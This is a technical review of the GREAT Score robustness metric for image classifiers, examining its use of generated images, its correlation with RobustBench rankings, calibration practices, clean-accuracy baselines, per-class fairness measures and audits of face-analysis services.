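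Sehwag and colleagues found that the Inception Score is a poor guide to how robust a network trained on a generator's images will be on real images. For each of seven generators, they adversarially trained a network on a million generated images and measured its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images. They also trained a second network on the same images without attacks and measured its clean accuracy.

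| Generator | Source of the labels | Inception Score | Clean accuracy on real images | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Separate classifier | 9.46 | 94.8% | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | Requested class | 10.24 | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | Separate classifier | 8.34 | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | Separate classifier | 8.51 | 92.7% | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Requested class | 9.17 | 87.4% | 33.7% |
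| NDA | Requested class | 8.47 | 84.9% | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | Requested class | 9.16 | 86.7% | 32.4% |

The Spearman correlation between Inception Score and robust accuracy is only 0.43. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones, ranks the seven generators in the same order as the Inception Score, so its correlation is no better. The ranking by ARC matches the ranking by robust accuracy exactly. StyleGAN is first by Inception Score and FID, but its images gave a robust accuracy eight points lower than DDPM's, and lower than the 48.7% from the 50,000 real training images.

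Labels may explain part of this. Three of the generators don't accept a class as input, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled their images with a classifier that is 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. These three have the highest clean accuracies in the table. The four generators whose images were labelled with the requested class may have produced more wrong labels, though they also differ from the others in many other ways. When the images are used for evaluation, a separate classifier's mistakes are treated as correct labels, which favours models that make the same mistakes.

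These results show that two standard measures of image quality can miss differences that matter for robustness. They don't show directly which generator gives the most accurate scores, because they come from training on generated images and testing on real ones, which is the reverse of what the GREAT Score does.

### The same models on generated and real images

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues themselves, who scored all 17 CIFAR-10 models on 500 generated images and on 500 real test images. They also ran AutoAttack on the generated images, and RobustBench provides its results on the real test set. Both use an L2 perturbation size of 0.5. These are seven of the models:

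| Model | GREAT Score, generated | GREAT Score, real | Robust accuracy, generated | Robust accuracy, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi_extra | 0.507 | 0.465 | 87.2% | 82.3% |
| Gowal_extra | 0.534 | 0.481 | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Rebuffi_70_ddpm | 0.451 | 0.377 | 90.6% | 80.4% |
| Augustin_WRN_extra | 0.525 | 0.525 | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| Sehwag | 0.227 | 0.227 | 89.2% | 77.2% |
| Sehwag_R18 | 0.236 | 0.176 | 88.6% | 74.4% |
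| Ding2020MMA | 0.112 | 0.080 | 77.6% | 66.1% |

The GREAT Score is lower on real images than on generated ones for 15 models and the same for two. The average drop across all 17 is 0.048, or 14% of the average score. Robust accuracy is higher on generated images for every model, by 10.8 percentage points on average. With 500 images, each robust accuracy has a standard error of only about 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the difference. The generated images are easier to classify, and any wrong labels among them would have reduced the measured difference.

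The difference varies by model. Robust accuracy rises by only 5 to 7 points for Rebuffi_extra, Gowal_extra and Augustin_WRN_extra, the three models whose names indicate extra training images from outside CIFAR-10. It rises by 10 to 14 points for the other 14 models. GREAT Scores are at most 10% lower on real images for these three models, and 12% to 29% lower for all the others except Sehwag.

A likely explanation is that the generated images resemble the training images, since the generator and the classifiers all learned from CIFAR-10. Classifiers usually do better on their training images than on new ones, and extra training data reduce this advantage. The generated images would then partly test how well a classifier has learned its training set. The four models with the highest robust accuracy on generated images fit this explanation, because all four trained on images from a diffusion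 model that had learned from CIFAR-10.

This changes how AutoAttack ranks the models. Rebuffi_extra and Rebuffi_70_ddpm have the same architecture, but the first trained with extra real images and the second with generated ones. Rebuffi_extra is 1.9 points ahead on real images and 3.4 points behind on generated ones. Gowal_extra falls from second place to eleventh. Over all 17 models, the correlation between AutoAttack's two rankings is 0.73. Some of the disagreement is sampling error, because many models are nearly tied on the 500 generated images.

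The GREAT Score's ranking changes much less, with a correlation of 0.97 between generated and real images. Two models, Augustin_WRN_extra and Sehwag, account for every change in the order except two swaps between nearly tied neighbours. Their scores match to three decimal places on both sets, which is odd because the other 15 all drop. A small change would fit the pattern for Augustin_WRN_extra but not for Sehwag, whose score may have been miscopied in one of the columns.

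Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.6618 between RobustBench and the uncalibrated GREAT Score on generated images. Recomputing it from their published scores gives 0.618 for the generated images and 0.6618 for the real ones, so the reported value appears to come from the real images. With 17 models, the difference is too small to prove that real images give a better ranking, but it doesn't support the idea that the generator improves agreement with RobustBench.

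Shah and colleagues also obtained 0.662 and present it as matching the original result. In describing their method, they mention both the standard test sets and GAN-generated samples. But their scores are almost equal to the real-image scores, in exactly the same order, and average 0.046 lower than the generated-image scores. They therefore seem to have confirmed the result for real images, not for generated ones.

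On ImageNet, the generated images seem harder than real ones. Under AutoAttack, four of the five models have a robust accuracy 6 to 9 points lower on images from BigGAN, the generator Li and colleagues used for this dataset, than RobustBench reports for real images. The comparison is less reliable than on CIFAR-10, because RobustBench uses the L-infinity norm for ImageNet and Li and colleagues don't state clearly which norm they used on the generated images. Wrong labels could be one cause of the lower accuracy, since a generator has many more classes to confuse on ImageNet, which has a thousand. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a fixed correction on the assumption that generated images always inflate the score.

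### When an evaluator needs a generator

Where a suitable test set exists, it is a better choice than generated images. The formula for the local score works on any labelled image, so a generator is optional. A generator can supply unlimited images, but this matters little when the test set is large. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, Hoeffding's inequality limits the sampling error of the GREAT Score to 0.017 with 95% confidence. Switching to generated images changed the scores by 0.048 on average and by as much as 0.094.

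A generator is useful when the evaluator can't get real images. For example, a hospital may be unable to share its scans with an outside auditor but willing to share a generator trained on them. The hospital could then score a few classifiers on both real and generated scans and publish the differences. These would show the auditor roughly how much using generated scans raises or lowers the scores, though they wouldn't give a guarantee for other classifiers. The hospital would also have to check that the generator doesn't reproduce individual patients' scans.

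Scarce data are a harder case because a generator trained on a few hundred images can produce millions more but has little information about the kinds of image missing from its training set. The score's sampling error will look very small, but the error from the missing kinds of image remains and is difficult to detect. If the evaluator has real images that neither the generator nor the classifier was trained on, scoring the classifier on those too gives at least a rough check.

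## Agreement with attack-based rankings

The GREAT Score could be useful even without a valid proof. If it ranked models in the same order that strong attacks do, an evaluator could compare them in seconds instead of hours. Li and colleagues report that its ranking is "highly aligned" with RobustBench's. This agreement is their main evidence that the score measures robustness.

### How the comparison works

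Li and colleagues took 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench's L2 list and five models from its ImageNet list, leaving out any model with a robust accuracy of zero. They ranked the models by GREAT Score, computed on 500 generated images. They then compared this ranking with two based on AutoAttack, one published by RobustBench using real test images and one they produced by attacking the 500 generated images. On CIFAR-10, both AutoAttack rankings use an L2 perturbation size of 0.5.

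Robust accuracy is a pass rate at one perturbation size. At size 0.5, an image with a minimal perturbation of 0.51 counts in full and an image with 0.49 doesn't count at all. The GREAT Score averages margins without fixing a size. Li and colleagues argue that the two measures are complementary and need not match perfectly. They point out that AutoAttack's own ranking changes with the chosen size. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, its rankings at sizes 0.3 and 0.7 have a Spearman correlation of 0.9485.

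That is a small disagreement. If it concerns the same 17 models, the squared differences in rank add up to 42, compared with 312 between RobustBench and the uncalibrated GREAT Score. The mean CW perturbation is an average over images, like the GREAT Score, and on the generated images it has a correlation of 0.85 with AutoAttack's pass rate. Replacing a pass rate with an average therefore lowers agreement somewhat, but the uncalibrated GREAT Score's agreement is much lower still.

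### Results for the 17 CIFAR-10 models

Li and colleagues report a correlation with RobustBench of 0.6618 before calibration and 0.8971 after it. With AutoAttack on the generated images, the correlation is 0.3690 before and 0.6941 after. The two AutoAttack rankings have a correlation of 0.7296 with each other. The following values come from the published results for each model, so they differ slightly from some of the reported ones:

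| Ranking | RobustBench | AutoAttack, generated images | Mean CW perturbation, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score, uncalibrated | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| GREAT Score, calibrated | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| AutoAttack, generated images | 0.73 | – | 0.85 |
| Mean CW perturbation, generated images | 0.75 | 0.85 | – |

Since the reported 0.6618 appears to come from real images, the like-for-like effect of calibration is a rise from 0.62 to 0.90.

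Without calibration, the score agrees only weakly with either attack on the images used to compute it. Its agreement with RobustBench is stronger but uncertain. If the 17 models were a random sample of robust models, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.62 would run from 0.18 to 0.85.

Some models move a long way between the rankings:

| Model | Rank on RobustBench | Rank by uncalibrated score | Rank by calibrated score |
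|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Augustin_WRN | 7 | 1 | 6 (tied) |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Gowal | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Augustin2020Adversarial | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Rony2019Decoupling | 16 | 10 | 14 |

Augustin2020Adversarial is second by uncalibrated score and thirteenth on RobustBench. With only 17 models in the list, leaving this one out raises the correlation from 0.62 to 0.78. An evaluator who picked the model with the highest uncalibrated score would choose Augustin_WRN, which has a robust accuracy of 76.25%, over Rebuffi_extra, which has 82.32%.

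The ranking errors appear to be related to training method. All three Augustin models, whose training also uses images from outside the dataset, are among the top four by uncalibrated score, but the most robust of the three has the lowest score among them. The four Rebuffi models are in the same order by GREAT Score as on RobustBench. This is probably because training methods affect a network's confidence differently, so a margin of 0.4 under one method is not equivalent to 0.4 under another. The uncalibrated score may therefore work better for comparing models trained in the same way, although four models are too few to establish this.

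### Calibration on the models being ranked

The jump to 0.90 comes from a temperature that Li and colleagues chose using the CW results for the same 17 models. These are the best results they report for each of the four output layers they tried:

| Output layer | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack, generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature | −0.50 | −0.53 |
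| Sigmoid with temperature | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid with temperature | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax with temperature | 0.90 | 0.69 |

They kept the last layer. Their table lists correlations only with RobustBench and AutoAttack, not with the CW results, so they seem to have chosen the layer using the rankings the score was supposed to predict.

The 0.90 correlation therefore measures how well the method can fit these 17 models. It doesn't show whether the same layer and temperature would rank an eighteenth model correctly, which a buyer needs to know. An evaluator could test this by choosing both settings on some of the models and computing the correlation on the others. Li and colleagues held out no models, though this test would have needed little extra computation because it could reuse the networks' stored raw outputs.

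Chance alone does not explain a correlation of 0.90. For 17 models in random order, the Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the highest correlation among four independent random orders would average only about 0.26. Searching over temperatures adds more chances for a lucky fit, but neighbouring temperatures give almost the same ranking. The calibrated score very probably contains information about robustness. It is unknown how much of the correlation would remain for new models.

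The temperature search maximised agreement with the CW perturbations, yet the calibrated score agrees better with RobustBench (0.90) than with those perturbations (0.77). It also agrees with RobustBench better than either attack on the generated images does. Choosing the layer by its agreement with RobustBench may have contributed to this pattern, which makes the 0.90 harder to interpret.

Calibration also brings the best models' scores close together. The nine highest calibrated scores lie between 1.199 and 1.216, although the robust accuracies of these models range from 72.91% to 82.32%. If a model switched from a confident right answer to a wrong one on just one of the 500 images, its score would fall by about 0.0025. Six of the eight gaps between adjacent scores in this group are smaller than that, so a different sample of images could easily reorder the models.

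The −0.50 for the softmax means that, even at the best temperature, this layer tended to give less robust CIFAR-10 models higher scores. Auditors of services that return only softmax probabilities can't use the layer that worked.

### Five ImageNet models

On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the softmax without calibration. These are their results:

| Model | GREAT Score | Robust accuracy on RobustBench | Robust accuracy, generated images |
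|---|---|---|---|
| Trans1 | 0.504 | 38.14% | 30.4% |
| Trans2 | 0.443 | 34.96% | 25.8% |
| LIBRARY | 0.449 | 29.22% | 30.6% |
| Fast | 0.273 | 26.24% | 19.2% |
| Trans3 | 0.275 | 25.32% | 19.6% |

The paper's text gives a correlation of 0.8 between the GREAT Score and RobustBench, and 0.6 between the two AutoAttack rankings. The table's caption gives 0.9 and 0.872 for the same comparisons. Computing the correlations from the printed values gives 0.8 and 0.6, so the text is right. With five models and no ties, a Spearman correlation is always a multiple of 0.1, which rules out 0.872. The 0.9 equals the correlation between the GREAT Score and AutoAttack on the generated images.

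Five models are too few to support Li and colleagues' description of this result as "almost perfect ranking alignment". Of the 120 possible orders, 8 have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, and another 8 have −0.8 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.13, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The GREAT Score reverses RobustBench's order for two pairs, placing Trans2 below LIBRARY and Fast below Trans3, but the scores differ by only 0.006 and 0.002. With another 500 images, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.

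The comparison also mixes norms, because the GREAT Score concerns L2 perturbations while RobustBench ranks ImageNet models by their robustness to L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that RobustBench has no L2 list for ImageNet. A model can resist one kind of perturbation better than the other, so even a perfect L2 measure might not reproduce this ranking.

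### Clean accuracy as a baseline

A new measure for ranking robust models should do better than the simplest alternative, clean accuracy. Clean accuracy also takes one forward pass per image, and it works for services that return only a label. Li and colleagues don't report how well clean accuracy ranks their models, but anyone can calculate this because Croce and colleagues publish the clean accuracy of every model in RobustBench's downloadable collection.

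For the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 112. With 17 models, the correlation is

1 − 6 · 112 / (17 · 288) = 0.863.

Clean accuracy therefore ranks these models far better than the uncalibrated GREAT Score (0.62) and almost as well as the calibrated one (0.90). With so few models, a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 means little. On ImageNet, clean accuracy puts the five models in the same order as RobustBench, a correlation of 1.

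The baseline also does well on the other lists in the collection, counting only defended models:

| RobustBench list | Defended models | Correlation between clean and robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 75 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 29 | 0.91 |

CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. Larger networks, more training data and better training methods tend to raise both accuracies, which probably explains most of the agreement. The relationship can disappear when clean accuracies are close, as it does among the four best CIFAR-10 models on the L2 list, which are within 0.6 percentage points of one another.

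The uncalibrated GREAT Score correlates more strongly with clean accuracy (0.78) than with robust accuracy (0.62). Its correlation with robust accuracy is −0.18 after controlling for clean accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero with 17 models. There is therefore no evidence here that the uncalibrated score adds information about the robust accuracy ranking beyond what clean accuracy provides.

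The calibrated score does better, with a partial correlation of about 0.7. On generated images, it also correlates more strongly with attack results than test-set clean accuracy does (0.69 versus 0.49 for AutoAttack, and 0.77 versus 0.44 for the CW perturbations). These results favour the GREAT Score, but they are weakened, like the 0.90 correlation, because the calibration used attacks on the same images and models.

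Clean accuracy is not a measure of robustness. The undefended CIFAR-10 network has a higher clean accuracy than 16 of the 17 models, but no robust accuracy. Adding it to the list lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.60. Clean accuracy works as a baseline only because nearly all the models on RobustBench are robust to some degree. A high correlation on such a list shows that a measure can rank robust models, but not that it can tell a robust model from a fragile one. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, criticises RobustBench for omitting undefended baselines, although RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lists each include one undefended network.

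### Calibrating without attacks

In their April 2026 extension of the GREAT Score, Shah and colleagues calibrate to clean accuracy instead of CW results. They report that this raises the correlation with RobustBench from 0.662 to 0.871 on CIFAR-10 (temperature 2.70) and from 0.900 to 1.000 on ImageNet (temperature 0.10).

Shah and colleagues justify this by a "well-established monotonic relationship" between robustness and clean accuracy, citing a 2019 paper called *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. But that paper is known for the opposite claim. *VanillaBench* describes it as a theoretical analysis showing that the trade-off between the two is inherent. Shah and colleagues limit their claim to models from the same family of defences, and they acknowledge that the relationship may not hold across very different architectures. The RobustBench lists support a positive relationship among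 defended models, but not in general.

The calibrated CIFAR-10 correlation of 0.871 reported in the GREAT Score paper doesn't match the paper's own table. The table's calibrated scores for the 17 models have a correlation of about 0.52 with RobustBench, below even the uncalibrated 0.662. For example, Rony2019Decoupling ranks fourth by calibrated score but sixteenth on RobustBench.

The printed scores also don't fit the method. Their correlation with clean accuracy, which the search was supposed to maximise, is 0.71, but the uncalibrated scores, at a temperature of 1, reach 0.83. The search covered temperatures from 0.01 to 10, which includes 1, so it should have found a better value than 2.70. The printed column, the temperature or the description of the method must be wrong. The reported 0.871 has no support until Shah and colleagues correct this. Even if it were right, it would be only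 0.008 above the correlation for clean accuracy alone.

On ImageNet, the printed scores do give a perfect correlation, but clean accuracy already ranks these five models in the same order as RobustBench, so any score that ranks them by clean accuracy must match RobustBench too. The calibration also largely turns the GREAT Score back into clean accuracy, because a temperature of 0.10 makes the softmax very sharp and brings each score close to a limit of 1.253 times the clean accuracy. The five calibrated scores are between 85% and 93% of this limit when it is calculated from the clean accuracies on RobustBench.

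### Other measures that avoid attacks

CLEVER, an earlier attack-free measure of robustness, relies on sampled gradients, and its reliability is disputed. Goodfellow (2018) argues in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker, misleads CLEVER just as it misleads attacks.

The example puts a rounding step h in front of a fragile network g, giving a new network f(x) = g(h(x)). Rounding each pixel value to one of 255 levels hardly changes the picture. But the output of h is constant between one level and the next, so the gradient of f is zero at almost every point. CLEVER samples only zero gradients, so it scores f as extremely robust, as it would a constant function.

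A rounding step has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory excludes it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. The new function has a finite Lipschitz constant, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the random points CLEVER samples will almost certainly miss them all. Ordinary rounding errors in a computer can have a similar effect, and CLEVER's output does not show when this happens.

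Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any rounding step and can ignore it when they compute gradients. They tested this with 100 random images on a 121-layer ImageNet network, adding either JPEG compression or rounding from 8 bits per colour to 3. For attacks towards the runner-up class, the mean CLEVER score was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with compression, so masking didn't inflate the score. They also note that CLEVER uses the raw outputs, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated sigmoid.

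This answers the objection when the evaluator knows how the network masks its gradients. It doesn't help an outside auditor without access to the network's code, and it doesn't provide the missing warning.

The GREAT Score uses no gradients, so a rounding step would leave it almost unchanged, which is an improvement on CLEVER. But it is vulnerable to another cause of gradient masking, very large raw outputs. The model in Croce and Hein's example, which defeated a weak attack, had such outputs. Large outputs also produce high confidence, so with a softmax they would raise the GREAT Score without making the model any more robust.

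*RDI* (2025), a more recent measure, computes a robustness score from statistics of a model's internal features. The paper compares this score with accuracy under four attacks on five image datasets and finds that the two rise together. In *Auto-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports that RDI ranks CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, and is about 30 times faster to compute. The Kendall correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.81 means that the rankings agree on about 90% of pairs.

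On the 17 L2 models, clean accuracy has a Kendall correlation of 0.72 with RobustBench, and the calibrated GREAT Score has 0.75. RDI may be better than both, but the figures may come from different sets of models, and comparing RDI with clean accuracy on the same models would be more informative. Talluri also warns that researchers had validated RDI only on convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. Transformers, which process images differently, now hold many of the top places on the ImageNet list.

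*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests whether models that process images more like humans are also harder to attack. Average scores on benchmarks of human likeness correlate only weakly with robust accuracy. The correlations vary widely between individual benchmarks, and some change considerably with perturbation size. Benchmarks based on human behaviour often correlate negatively with robust accuracy at medium and large perturbations. This is a reason to test any proposed predictor of robust accuracy at several perturbation sizes, but nobody has published such a test for the GREAT Score.

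The best evidence that margins contain information about robustness comes from comparing images within one model. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model margin-consistent if images with a larger margin between the two highest raw outputs are always further from the decision boundary. They estimated the distance to the boundary for all 10,000 test images with an attack that looks for the smallest successful L-infinity perturbation. In most of the robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models they tested, the margin and the distance had a strong rank correlation, up to 0.86. Two CIFAR-10 models were exceptions. One of them came from the same research project as Ding2020MMA, which ranked lowest of the 17 models in the GREAT Score study.

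Margin consistency doesn't justify comparing the margins of different models. Suppose the margin is always ten times the distance to the decision boundary in one model and twice that distance in another. Both models are margin-consistent, but the first has the larger mean margin whenever its images are, on average, more than a fifth as far from the boundary as the second's. Comparing models by GREAT Score assumes a common scale, which research on margin consistency doesn't provide.

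Ngnawé and colleagues use margins differently to avoid the problem. They prove that in a margin-consistent model, for any perturbation size, some margin threshold separates the images whose predictions an attacker can change from the rest. An evaluator can therefore attack a small sample to find the threshold, then count how many of the remaining images have margins above it. They report that this method accurately estimates robust accuracy for margin-consistent models. Because each model has its own threshold, differences in margin scale between models don't matter.

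An evaluator can also attack fewer images. In a tutorial, Croce and colleagues run two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images in 17 seconds. They get a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 59.53% for the full evaluation of the same model. Most of this difference is probably sampling error, since 50 images give a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With 500 images, the standard error would be about 2 points and the attacks would take around three minutes. That is much slower than computing the GREAT Score, but the result is on the same scale as RobustBench and needs no calibration.

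### Models missing from the comparison

No published test shows how the GREAT Score ranks undefended models. Li and colleagues excluded them from their set of 22 models, and Shah and colleagues used the same set. This is the most important gap, because an auditor's first task is often to find out whether a model has any robustness. Undefended networks are usually very confident, so they would probably get high scores. If the undefended CIFAR-10 network came first by calibrated score, adding it to the 17 models would lower the correlation with RobustBench from 0.90 to 0.60.

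Models with masked gradients are also missing, mostly because RobustBench's admission rules exclude them. A few entries would still make a useful test. One model on the L-infinity list has a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench ranks it by a lower figure, 64.20%. The model adds a component to an existing robust network, and adversarial examples made for the original network reduced the new model's accuracy to 64.20%. A good attack-free measure should rank the model according to the lower figure, but nobody has reported whether the GREAT Score does.

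The tested models are also old. Li and colleagues describe their selection as all the neural networks on RobustBench, but none of the 17 CIFAR-10 models is newer than 2021. By the time the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, the L2 list had three newer models, which are now its top three. On the ImageNet list, the five tested models rank among the bottom six of 29 defended entries. The best of the five has a robust accuracy of 38.14%, compared with 59.68% for the current leader, a transformer.

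A fair test would keep the output layer and temperature from the 17 models and apply them to these newer models, several undefended networks and some networks with masked gradients. It would also include the correlation for clean accuracy on the same list. The test would need little compute, because the GREAT Score takes only seconds or minutes per model and RobustBench already provides the attack results for its entries.

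## Results for classes, commercial services and language models

An overall score can hide large differences, such as a classifier being reliable on trucks but unreliable on cats. Shah and colleagues therefore compute the GREAT Score separately for each class, and Li and colleagues compute it for groups of faces. Li and colleagues later applied the same formula to language models, where it is less clear what the size of a perturbation means.

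### A breakdown by class

The score of class k, written s_k, is the mean local score over the images whose correct label is k. If n_k of the N images belong to that class, then

GREAT Score = Σ (n_k / N) · s_k, summed over all classes.

This is exact because every image belongs to one class and counts once. Shah and colleagues found no numerical error for any of their 22 models. That confirms their code works, but any other quantity averaged over images would pass the same check.

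These are the uncalibrated class scores of two CIFAR-10 models:

| Class | Rebuffi_extra | Engstrom2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.528 | 0.115 |
| Automobile | 0.616 | 0.232 |
| Bird | 0.373 | 0.092 |
| Cat | 0.283 | 0.038 |
| Deer | 0.341 | 0.077 |
| Dog | 0.368 | 0.024 |
| Frog | 0.441 | 0.102 |
| Horse | 0.562 | 0.168 |
| Ship | 0.553 | 0.158 |
| Truck | 0.582 | 0.258 |
| All classes | 0.465 | 0.126 |

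Shah and colleagues summarise such a list with four measures. For K classes with a mean class score of s̄, these are:

- Robustness Disparity Index = highest s_k − lowest s_k
- Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient = Σ_i Σ_j |s_i − s_j| / (2K² · s̄)
- Worst-Case Class Robustness = lowest s_k
- Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score = s̄ − λ · (highest s_k − lowest s_k)

The disparity index, called the class gap below, is unrelated to the robustness measure named RDI. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, is 0 if all classes have the same score and approaches 1 if only one of many classes has a nonzero score.

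Rebuffi_extra's worst class score is 0.283, for cats, and its best is 0.616, so the class gap is 0.333. The Gini coefficient is half the average difference between class scores, divided by the mean score. Over all 100 pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself, the average difference is 0.126. The mean score is 0.465, so the coefficient is 0.135. Shah and colleagues set the penalty weight λ to 0.5, which gives a penalised score of 0.465 − 0.5 · 0.333, or 0.298.

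The penalty changes some ranks. Augustin2020Adversarial falls from second place to fifth because it has the widest class gap, 0.435. The penalty weight of 0.5 is a choice, and a different weight would give a different ranking.

Cat is the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dog in the other four. Automobile is the strongest in ten of the 17. Shah and colleagues infer that the weakness comes from the data rather than the training method, since cats and dogs look alike and vehicles are distinctive. This is plausible, but the 17 models come from only ten research projects, and all were trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs.

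The score for cats could also be low because the model misclassifies more cat images, since each misclassified image counts as zero. A low score therefore doesn't show that cat images are easier to attack. Shah and colleagues don't compare their class scores with attack results for each class. They do cite 2021 work by Benz, Zhang and colleagues in which robust accuracy differed by more than 30 percentage points between classes, so large differences do exist, whether or not the GREAT Score measures them well.

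### Wider gaps at higher scores

Shah and colleagues report that models with higher scores have wider class gaps, and they see this as evidence of a tension between robustness and fairness. Across the 17 models, the Spearman correlation between the mean score and the class gap is 0.90.

Much of this pattern arises because no class can score below zero, so a model whose scores are all close to zero can't have a wide gap. Halving all of a model's local scores would halve its class gap, although the classes would be proportionally as unequal as before. The Gini coefficient would stay the same because it divides by the mean.

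In the table, Engstrom2019 has a narrower gap between its best and worst classes than Rebuffi_extra, 0.234 against 0.333. But its best class scores eleven times as high as its worst, compared with about twice as high for Rebuffi_extra, and its Gini coefficient is 0.327 against 0.135. Over all 17 models, the correlation between the mean score and the Gini coefficient is −0.81, so by this measure, higher-scoring models tend to have more equal scores across classes.

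The pattern is also weak among models that score well above zero. For the nine models with a mean above 0.3, the correlation between mean and class gap is only 0.37. When RobustBench's robust accuracy replaces the mean score, the correlation is 0.60 with the class gap and −0.67 with the Gini coefficient, so the direction again depends on which of these two measures is used.

The five models with a mean score above 0.45 score at least 0.218 on their worst class, while the six with a mean below 0.2 score at most 0.054. These figures don't show that robustness reduces fairness, and they give someone who cares most about the weakest class no reason to avoid the high-scoring models.

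### Fifty images per class

Each class has fewer images than the whole dataset, so class scores are less certain than the overall score. From Hoeffding's inequality, Shah and colleagues derive that, with probability 1 − δ, every class score is within

√(π · ln(2K/δ) / (4n))

of its true value, where n is the number of images per class. For CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images per class and 95% confidence, this is 0.069. The error in the class gap can be twice as large, or 0.137. For Rebuffi_extra, this is enough to establish that cats score lower than automobiles, but not that they score lower than deer.

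ImageNet has only 50 test images for each of its 1,000 classes. The bound is then

√(π · ln(40,000) / 200) = 0.41,

and 0.82 for the class gap. A figure caption in the paper gives about 0.35, which is too low for either. The largest possible score is 1.253, so an error of 0.41 covers a third of the range in each direction.

Shah and colleagues report class gaps between 1.13 and 1.23 for the five ImageNet models, and worst-class scores between 0.000 and 0.009. They describe the two models at 0.000 as having a class with "zero certified robustness". With so many classes, sampling error tends to make the lowest score too low and the highest too high, so the measured gap tends to exceed the true one.

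The low scores are still informative, since Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread. If all 50 sampled images of a class score zero, then with 95% confidence over all 1,000 classes, fewer than 18% of the class's images would score above zero, and the true class score is below 0.23. The two models score 0.280 and 0.360 overall, so their worst classes are weaker than average.

However, a zero mostly means the network misclassified the images without any attack, which an evaluator could learn from clean accuracy by class. The fairness-penalised score doesn't help either, because the class gaps are so close to the maximum that all five models score below zero.

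### Six face-analysis services

Li and colleagues used the GREAT Score to audit six face-analysis services that classify gender. The score can be calculated using only the probabilities each service returns for "male" and "female".

They produced the faces with InterFaceGAN, a generator trained on celebrity photographs that lets the user control attributes such as age and glasses. They made 500 faces for each of four groups: old, young, with eyeglasses and without. The generator doesn't supply a gender label, so they used the predictions of another classifier, called FAN, as the correct answers. They then uploaded the faces to each service and computed these scores:

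| Service | Overall | Young | Old | Without eyeglasses | With eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.048 | 1.029 | 1.097 | 1.134 | 0.931 |
| ARSA-Technology | 0.953 | 0.958 | 1.033 | 1.082 | 0.739 |
| Luxand | 0.944 | 0.912 | 1.091 | 1.010 | 0.673 |
| DeepFace | 0.872 | 0.774 | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.763 |
| BetaFace | 0.783 | 0.662 | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.547 |
| Inferdo | 0.580 | 0.487 | 0.707 | 0.669 | 0.458 |

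Luxand's four groups average 0.922, not the 0.944 in the paper, but it ranks third either way.

Every service scores 0.203 to 0.426 lower on faces with glasses. With 500 faces per group, Hoeffding's inequality allows a sampling error of about 0.11 in the difference between two groups, so chance doesn't explain the drop. Li and colleagues suggest that the services may rely on glasses as a misleading cue.

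The GREAT Score paper singles out BetaFace, Inferdo and DeepFace as having large differences between age groups and calls the other services' scores comparable. That description fits Baidu and ARSA-Technology, whose differences of 0.068 and 0.075 are within the sampling error, but not Luxand, whose difference of 0.179 is almost as large as DeepFace's 0.205.

With two classes, the local score of a correctly classified face is 1.253 · (2p − 1), where p is the probability the service gives to the labelled gender. Baidu's overall score of 1.048 could mean that the service gave the labelled gender a probability of 92% on every face, or that it was always certain but disagreed with the label on 16% of the faces. Li and colleagues don't report how often the services agreed with the labels, so readers can't tell low confidence from errors.

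Some of the errors may also come from FAN. If glasses made FAN mislabel an extra 16% of faces, an accurate and confident service would lose 0.20 on that group, about as much as Baidu did. The generator could cause a similar problem if its faces with glasses also differed in other ways, such as by looking less clearly male or female. But all the services received the same faces and labels, so faults in them don't easily explain why BetaFace lost twice as much as Baidu.

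Comparing services is harder because some companies may sharpen their probabilities more than others. Differences between groups within one service are more informative because the same output layer produced both scores.

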